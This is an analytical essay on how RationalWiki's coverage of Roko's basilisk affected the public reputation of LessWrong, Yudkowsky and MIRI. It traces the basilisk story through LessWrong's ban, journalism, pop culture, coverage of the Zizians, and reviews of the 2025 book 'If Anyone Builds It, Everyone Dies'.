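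RationalWiki's *LessWrong* article tells the story under the heading "How Yudkowsky deals with critics", without naming the blogger, XiXiDu. It quotes the header, remarks sarcastically that this was no doubt an entirely reasonable thing to ask, and objects that most of the posts didn't mention Yudkowsky. XiXiDu's own estimate that much less than 1% of his writing since 2001 concerned Yudkowsky or MIRI supports the objection. However, the article omits his offer to print whatever MIRI wanted, which makes the demand look unprompted. It also doesn't say that Yudkowsky gave way about the unrelated posts, though it does report that the disclaimers ended up only "where relevant".

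The editors also write that LessWrong members had followed the blogger around the internet to harass him and call him a liar, but the page marks this claim as needing a citation. XiXiDu did complain of personal attacks, writing that a horde of people had set upon him in one discussion. Another user checked and found four critics, only one of whom had criticised him personally, and about two people on his side. XiXiDu then agreed that he had overreacted. This settles only that episode, and neither side documented the rest of the alleged harassment.

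LessWrong's users disagreed about Yudkowsky's terms. One called them a cult leader's demand for "Stalin-style self-critique". Another thought the only reply XiXiDu had needed was "Good". This user wrote that LessWrong needed critics and a basic norm of kindness, and that XiXiDu's posts had shown what objections people worried about AI would have to face. Others were less sympathetic to XiXiDu. A doctoral student in philosophy reported losing a month or two of work because colleagues had looked up Yudkowsky, found the quotations and advised against citing him. One of XiXiDu's opponents said he could forgive being called a brainwashed cultist only so many times.

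Yudkowsky got most of what he wanted from the blog, but his demand gave RationalWiki's editors a quotation that made him look vain and controlling. The quotation is harder to explain away than the basilisk because he wrote the demand himself.

### MIRI's part

MIRI doesn't seem to have responded as an organisation to either RationalWiki or XiXiDu. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, came closest when he commented on XiXiDu's post. He wasn't sure MIRI would want to post counterclaims on someone else's blog. He described XiXiDu's criticism as a mix of fairly reasonable points, deliberate straw men and irrelevant attacks on Yudkowsky's character, but he hesitated to say even that in case XiXiDu felt obliged to defend himself again. After the two sides settled, Muehlhauser congratulated XiXiDu.

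Another commenter gave a less charitable reason for MIRI to keep quiet, saying an official answer would suggest that the blogger and the institute were of equal standing. Whatever its reason, the institute left individuals to defend its reputation. In the *xkcd* thread, one user asked whether MIRI had anyone to handle public relations, saying Yudkowsky was an amazing writer but wasn't suited to addressing people outside the field.

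### The explanation of October 2015

In the *xkcd* thread, several users had asked for a calm page to send people to. One wanted Yudkowsky to write it, and had not started it for fear that others would delete and rewrite it. Yudkowsky told XiXiDu that same month that he would probably put up a page soon. Eleven months later, in October 2015, LessWrong lifted the ban and published its wiki page. Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, announced both in a forum post.

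Bensinger hoped the page would mean that people no longer had to piece the affair together from fragments. He disputed what RationalWiki and *Slate* had said about Roko's aims and LessWrong's beliefs, but he also criticised his own side for leaving LessWrong's users unable to reply. He thought Yudkowsky's strategy had been bad whether or not the argument was dangerous. If someone might have been able to fix the argument, loudly scolding Roko in a public thread only drew attention to it. If not, banning the topic for years was a poor way to teach people about information hazards.

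He also told journalists and RationalWiki's editors that they were free to think the whole subject silly, but asked them not to leave readers with the impression that only forum hobbyists discussed Newcomb's problem, since professional philosophers disagree about it too. He compared leaving that impression to attacking string theory in front of people who had never heard of it and letting them think that only amateurs supported it.

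Contributors to the wiki page ask for evidence that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and say that the sources repeating the claim had offered none apart from the ban. They quote Gwern, a LessWrong user who thought that only a few people on the site took the basilisk very seriously. Gwern found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people and were talking to counterexamples. The contributors also admit that the ban made good information hard to collect, so the lack of evidence proves little either way.

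In the community survey the following spring, about three people had read the argument on the new page for every four who had read it on RationalWiki, which had a head start of several years. But the respondents belonged to LessWrong's own community, and outsiders were less likely to look at the new page first. In the long run, the page may have had its greatest effect on Wikipedia, whose editors now cite it more than any other source on the basilisk.

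One newcomer commenting on Bensinger's post suspected that Yudkowsky had staged the outburst to publicise his blog, since someone so clever would have foreseen the result. Bensinger replied that elaborate secret plots are rare and successful ones rarer still, and that Yudkowsky had probably just made a bad decision while angry and in a hurry. RationalWiki's editors say the ban ended because knowledge of the basilisk outside LessWrong had become overwhelming. The timing fits that explanation as well as it fits a change of heart.

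### What members tell newcomers

New users still ask about the basilisk, and over the years members have come to answer by explaining RationalWiki's role in the story. In 2022 one member told a newcomer that the wiki's editors had seen a post on LessWrong, assumed that it represented what every user believed, and taken Yudkowsky's deletion of it as proof that it was his darkest secret. The member said that because RationalWiki ranked high on Google, everyone who looked up LessWrong found its version, and every journalist who wrote about the community mentioned it. The member added that some people call this the Streisand effect and others call it citogenesis.

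The first part of the member's answer is a fair, if sarcastic, description of RationalWiki's earliest text on the subject. The wiki did rank high in search results, at least for the basilisk. The member offered no evidence for the claim about "every journalist", and Auerbach's worst mistakes in *Slate* were his own. The first of the two terms at the end puts the blame on Yudkowsky, and the second puts it on the wiki and the journalists who trusted it. The member mentioned the ban but not that it lasted five years or that it stopped users from correcting the story.

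Another commenter in the same thread offered an explanation that blamed no one. According to this commenter, LessWrong's users value taking strange ideas seriously, and the basilisk became more horrifying the more seriously anyone took it. People who had never taken it seriously couldn't see why anyone would censor it, so they talked about the censorship.

A member answering a different question accused Gerard of writing something negative on RationalWiki, waiting for a journalist to quote it, and then citing the journalist on Wikipedia. Gerard has maintained that he only followed reliable sources. The accusation doesn't fit the basilisk story very well, because another administrator added the story to Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. The same member said that RationalWiki's editors were left-wing and that this clouded their judgement. Somebody replied that one could as easily say that LessWrong's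 libertarianism clouded its users' judgement. The member then cited a survey in which Democrats outnumbered libertarians ten to one among the American users. The member's critic argued more persuasively that RationalWiki's editors promise their readers snark, so a complaint that they are uncharitable only shows that they aren't doing what LessWrong's users would like.

LessWrong also has a page listing criticisms of the community, including the basilisk. Much as RationalWiki's editors had said for years, the page says that the idea could harm only readers who accepted certain preconditions, which were "available nearly exclusively within the Less Wrong community".

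## How much RationalWiki shaped the public image of early AI risk advocates

LessWrong's users tend to conflate three claims when they blame RationalWiki for their reputation, though evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The first is that the wiki kept the basilisk story available while LessWrong's moderators were deleting it. The second is that its editors supplied the interpretation that other writers repeated. The third and broadest is that Yudkowsky, his institute and his readers would have a different public image if RationalWiki had never covered the subject.

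There is good evidence that RationalWiki kept the story available during the years of the ban, meaning that people read it there and would have had trouble finding it elsewhere. In the community's 2016 survey, far more people had read the argument on RationalWiki than in a news article, even though these respondents were in LessWrong's own circle and had the best chance of hearing about it some other way. Roko's post would have survived without the wiki, since other copies existed, but scholars and even LessWrong's contributors linked to RationalWiki's copy. Readers no longer depended on the wiki after October 2015, when LessWrong put up its own page.

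Showing that RationalWiki's editors supplied the interpretation requires finding something distinctive to their version in later accounts, along with some sign of where the writers got it. The few clear cases are minor, mainly a MetaFilter post and a blog by an admirer of the wiki. Auerbach probably used RationalWiki for his 2014 article in *Slate*, but he made his own mistakes and left out the claim that somebody had used the basilisk to raise money.

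Nobody can observe how the public would have seen early AI risk advocates without RationalWiki. The closest available evidence comes from the order of events, the strength of other causes, and coverage that leaves out the basilisk.

### When people began searching for it

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says the name only started trending on Google by late 2012. According to tracingwoodgrains's *Reliable Sources*, David Gerard constantly reworked the wiki's separate article on the basilisk from early 2013 onwards. If both dates are right, searches for the basilisk were already rising before Gerard did most of his work, so this work can't have started the rise.

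Both dates are less certain than they appear. The editors' only source is a link to Google Trends, which shows searches as a percentage of the busiest moment in the chosen period, not as a count, and rounds rare searches down to zero. The apparent start of a trend may therefore be when searches became common enough to register. The name was also less than two years old, so earlier searches wouldn't show up under it.

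The 2013 date comes from a public edit history, but it shows when Gerard became absorbed in the article, not when someone created it. RationalWiki's page on LessWrong had also alluded to the forbidden idea since 2010. "Late 2012" and "early 2013" could be only a few weeks apart.

The dates therefore make it less likely that one determined editor made the basilisk famous, but the wiki's earlier, briefer mention could have helped. Tiku's July 2012 article on New York's futurists fits the timing about as well as that mention does. Charles Stross's February 2013 blog post came too late to explain the first rise, though it may have added to it.

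Searches are also an awkward measure of RationalWiki's influence, because someone who types "Roko's basilisk" into Google has already heard the name. The wiki's page, which was at the top of the results by November 2014, could influence that person's opinion of the story but hadn't introduced them to it. It could have introduced the story to people who looked up LessWrong and found the basilisk mentioned in connection with it. The LessWrong member who answered *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) said this happened to everyone who looked up the forum. It must have happened to some people, but the top ranking that another user reported was for searches for the basilisk, not for LessWrong.

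### The ban and the selection problem

RationalWiki's own article provides some of the best evidence that the ban mattered more than the argument. *Roko's basilisk* says that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas and that other users voted down and ignored nearly all of them, but Yudkowsky's reaction set this one apart.

The ban also hurt the institute's image independently of outsiders. On 23 September 2010, two months after the deletion, a LessWrong user who had been helping the institute wrote that reading Roko's post and thinking about Yudkowsky's response and Roko's departure had turned its people into "scary-cult-like-weirdos" in the user's eyes. RationalWiki's editors quote the comment in a footnote, but the user was reacting to events on the forum.

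It is hard to know whether the deletion made Roko's post famous, as nearly everyone who mentions the Streisand effect says it did, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. Suppose moderators across the internet delete 10,000 strange posts and leave up 10,000 similar ones, and three of the deleted posts become famous but only one of the others does. Deletion has then tripled a post's chance of fame, but it has still worked 9,997 times out of 10,000. Someone who hears only about the famous cases will know of three suppressed posts, all failures, and will conclude that suppression never works.

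Now suppose that three of the posts left up also become famous. Deletion has then made no difference, but the same person still knows of three deleted posts that became famous. Telling these situations apart would require counting the deleted posts that everybody forgot.

The comparison with LessWrong's other silly posts is better, because some people do remember those, but it is also flawed. Yudkowsky deleted this post because it alarmed him, and a threat of torture that supposedly takes effect when someone reads about it would also appeal to anyone looking for a scary story. It might have spread even if users had voted it down and left it alone. The capital letters and the five-year ban surely gave journalists more to write about, and the ban probably did a lot to make the story famous. But searches didn't pick up for two years, which suggests that the story also needed other people to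 retell it.

### Horror, celebrities and Slate

Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes and trends, traces the story's spread in its entry *Roko's basilisk*. The timeline runs from Roko's post and Yudkowsky's response to the *Slate* article of July 2014 and a December 2015 YouTube video called "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man". Later entries cover television, pop music and a September 2025 joke about Rocco Bassilico, an executive working on Meta's smart glasses whose name sounds like the basilisk's. One post about him drew more than 10,000 likes in a day. The history doesn't mention RationalWiki. Because the site tracks popular culture, it may have overlooked a wiki whose influence was less visible, but the list shows how many ways there were to hear the story without reading any criticism of LessWrong.

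People who encountered the basilisk as horror fiction didn't necessarily learn anything about MIRI, though some got a distorted picture of it. RationalWiki's editors describe a 2018 sourcebook for a role-playing game in which a version of the basilisk takes over the "Machine Autonomy Research Association", whose founder is a high-school dropout with "more money than sense". The game's writers expected at least some players to recognise MIRI. They could have taken the caricature from RationalWiki, which also emphasises Yudkowsky's schooling, or from many other sources.

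The celebrity coverage reached far more people than RationalWiki did. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* is typical of the explainers that followed news of the couple in May 2018. That November, Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", a song about submitting to an AI, and Know Your Meme reports that the video had more than 400,000 views within 48 hours. That is about six times the number of visitors all of RationalWiki would have had in two days in late 2012. Most of the viewers probably never looked up the argument, so the comparison shows only that the wiki's audience was much smaller than a pop star's.

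The best argument that RationalWiki had a large effect is that it may have led to Auerbach's *Slate* article, which later journalists and Wikipedia's editors relied on heavily. If he wouldn't have written the article without the wiki, then RationalWiki contributed indirectly to much of what followed. It is hard to say whether he would have, because by July 2014 he could also have come across the basilisk on Stross's blog or in Yudkowsky's uncensored Reddit thread. He could have seen it on MetaFilter in June, but that post was mostly RationalWiki's text. *Slate*'s alarming headline did not come from RationalWiki, whose editors had been telling readers that the idea was silly.

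Responsibility for the story's spread can't be divided into percentages between Yudkowsky's ban and RationalWiki's coverage. If the story needed both a dramatic ban and a place where outsiders could read about it, removing either would have stopped it. A LessWrong user who blames RationalWiki and a RationalWiki editor who blames Yudkowsky could then both be right.

### The Zizians

In 2025 the basilisk appeared in news coverage of a small group that others called the Zizians. Ziz LaSota, a former participant in the Bay Area's rationalist community, had gathered the group, and by that January six people had died in violence connected with it. Christopher Beam (2025) reported on the case for the *New York Times* under the headline *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, which went further than the charges. Prosecutors suggested that LaSota was the force behind the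 violence but hadn't charged her with carrying out any of the killings, and her lawyer in Pennsylvania called her "wholly and unequivocally innocent" of the charges there.

Beam wrote that rationalists like to talk about the basilisk. In his summary, a future superintelligence will torture anyone who didn't help create it, so engineers should drop everything and build it now. He reported that LaSota couldn't stop thinking about the idea, and quoted her blog as evidence. She had concluded that if she didn't give up trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

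The threat she described is almost the reverse of the one in Beam's summary, in which the AI punishes people for failing to build it. LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for getting in their way. Someone with that fear would be tempted to give up on AI safety, rather than hurry to create a superintelligence as a believer in Beam's version would. Neither version matches Roko's, in which a benevolent AI punishes donors who gave too little. LaSota may well have started from Roko's argument, since all three threats come from a future AI that people are supposed to anticipate, but her words don't show that she accepted it.

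RationalWiki could have played a part here. According to Beam, LaSota began reading about AI risk and following LessWrong in the early 2010s, when the site still banned discussion of the basilisk, so she would have had to learn the details elsewhere or from someone in person. Beam doesn't say where she learned them, and nothing in his own account of the argument is specific to RationalWiki.

Other writers then strengthened his wording. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings*, which draws on Beam's interviews, calls LaSota "obsessed" with the basilisk. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* said that the thought experiment had heavily influenced the Zizians' philosophy, and the blogger Person quoted this to prove that some people were foolish enough to believe in it. Wikipedia's editors have since softened the claim. Earlier claims about the basilisk grew in the same way, but these started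 with a newspaper and didn't involve RationalWiki.

Beam's reporting gives little reason to think that the basilisk caused the violence. He wrote that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems". Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, told him there was about a 55 percent chance that LaSota would have led some other cult if she had never discovered rationalism. That number is a guess, and Mowshowitz had an interest in distancing the rationalist community from her.

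Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit whose workshops LaSota attended, was more critical of her own side. She told Beam that the belief that AI would either bring utopia or kill everybody was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". The Nation (2025) identified fear that AI could annihilate humanity as the constant element in the group's shifting ideology, and noted that many others in Silicon Valley share that fear. This connection is more awkward for AI risk advocates than the basilisk is, because it involves a belief they openly hold.

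### Reviews and profiles of Yudkowsky

The other large burst of coverage came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Some reviewers brought up the basilisk. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) mentioned that Musk and Grimes had bonded over a joke about it and that the idea came from Yudkowsky's forum. Watkins included this in a list of Yudkowsky's admirers and associates, next to the investor Peter Thiel's early funding of MIRI, to support his claim that "the worst people in the world" already admire Yudkowsky. He didn't explain the argument or mention the ban.

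Other writers found other things to criticise or marvel at. Kraus (2025) began *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, with Yudkowsky's announcement on April Fools' Day 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* opened by complaining of "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Clara Collier began *More Was Possible*, in the community's own magazine Asterisk, by calling the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* illustrated Yudkowsky's influence with two people his Harry Potter novel had inspired, LaSota and Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business.

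The *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky from the same month is the most useful for judging what RationalWiki changed, because it portrays him as an eccentric without mentioning the basilisk, at least in the version reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Its writer compares him to a doomsday preacher, reports that some people dismiss him as an extremist or a crank, and describes the golden top hat he used to wear, but also credits him with more or less inventing the field of AI safety. The writer spent time with Yudkowsky and made him look strange mostly by quoting him.

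Other writers still treat the basilisk as the natural place to start on the subject. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) opens with it as an idea popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", whom the writer calls the most exhausting humans who ever lived. The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes Carl Brown, who makes videos about software, using the basilisk against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Brown admits that some people worried about AI say they don't believe any version of it, but he argues that the story still shows what powers they think a superintelligence would have, and that it "sticks in people's heads" even when they're told they needn't take it seriously.

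Brown's sources are surprisingly respectable. He quotes Tom Chivers's largely sympathetic book to explain the argument and *Slate* to describe its effects on readers, and he takes his sentence about the ban word for word from LessWrong's own page, *Roko's basilisk*. LessWrong's users had wanted that page to give outsiders the facts, but Brown, a hostile critic, used it to ridicule them.

The table below lists ten pieces from 2025 and 2026. Some but not all came from searches that named the basilisk, so the share that mention it doesn't show how common such mentions are in coverage generally. The pieces by Beam and Futurism aren't independent. For three of the reviews, the table covers only the opening, where the reviewer chooses what to tell newcomers first.

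| Piece | Mentions the basilisk? | How it presents the basilisk, or what it uses instead | Source given with the mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, *New York Times* | Yes | A reason to build AI at once, and a preoccupation of LaSota's | LaSota's blog, for her own fears |
| Futurism | Yes | A "ghoulish thought experiment" that obsessed LaSota | None |
| Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) | Yes | One of several terms that make the Zizians hard to explain | None |
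| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Yes | A joke shared by Musk and Grimes | None |
| Defector | Yes | A favourite idea of tiresome people in technology | None |
| *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* | Yes | An "unhinged" belief that discredits the case for AI risk | Chivers's book and *Slate* |
| DT Next, from the *New York Times* | No | Yudkowsky's predictions, writing and influence | |
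| Kraus, Lawfare | Not in the opening | MIRI's "death with dignity" announcement | |
| Reason | Not in the opening | Weak premises and thought experiments | |
| Collier, Asterisk | Not in the opening | The book's incoherence | |

None of the six pieces that mention the basilisk names RationalWiki as a source for it. This is only weak evidence against the wiki's influence, because writers rarely cite a source for a story they expect readers to know, and some may have learned it from RationalWiki years ago. But the pieces also omit the wiki's most distinctive claim, that the basilisk was an argument for giving money. Like the wiki, they give the impression that the basilisk is typical of rationalists, but a writer could also get that impression from *Slate* or from the ban. The impression is misleading, since few respondents in the 2016 survey accepted Roko's argument without reservations.

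### Concern about AI grew anyway

While the story was spreading, the people it mocked were gaining influence. In 2010, the year of Roko's post, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. According to a DT Next profile, Sam Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and employees of leading AI companies still say, a little sheepishly, that his Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. Musk knew the basilisk well enough to make a pun on it, and he stayed interested in AI risk.

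Although Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky had once advised donors against supporting MIRI, the organization later gave MIRI millions of dollars. One grant-maker's change of mind doesn't represent funding across the field, but it shows that a sceptical donor who knew LessWrong well wasn't permanently put off.

Academic opinion has also moved a long way since 2010, when few researchers would discuss the subject. A *Guardian* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted on a blog by Currier, cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and it was 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. The survey doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 99%, but it shows that ordinary researchers now give some weight to a danger that people were once considered cranks for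 raising.

Paul Christiano, who often posted on LessWrong, went on to a leading position at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out*, The Wall Street Journal's report on the Zizians. Vice President J. D. Vance has said that he read "AI 2027", a long and alarming forecast, according to *The Atlantic*'s *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* reports this with some annoyance and accuses the pair of not really caring whether humanity survives. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he only wanted the world to turn back so that "we get to not die".

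The basilisk story may still have done harm. AI systems improved enormously over the same years, which gave people a reason to worry regardless of anyone's reputation, and the field might have grown faster without the ridicule. Karnofsky noticed that AI researchers were afraid of looking unserious. A story like this could cause that kind of fear, though he didn't connect it with the basilisk.

The growth suggests that the harm fell more on the advocates than on their cause. Governments and companies came to worry about advanced AI without embracing LessWrong, and a reader can now find the danger plausible and still think the people who first warned of it are ridiculous. "Doomer" has become an insult in Washington, and before his book tour Yudkowsky trimmed his beard and replaced his golden top hat with a plain newsboy cap.
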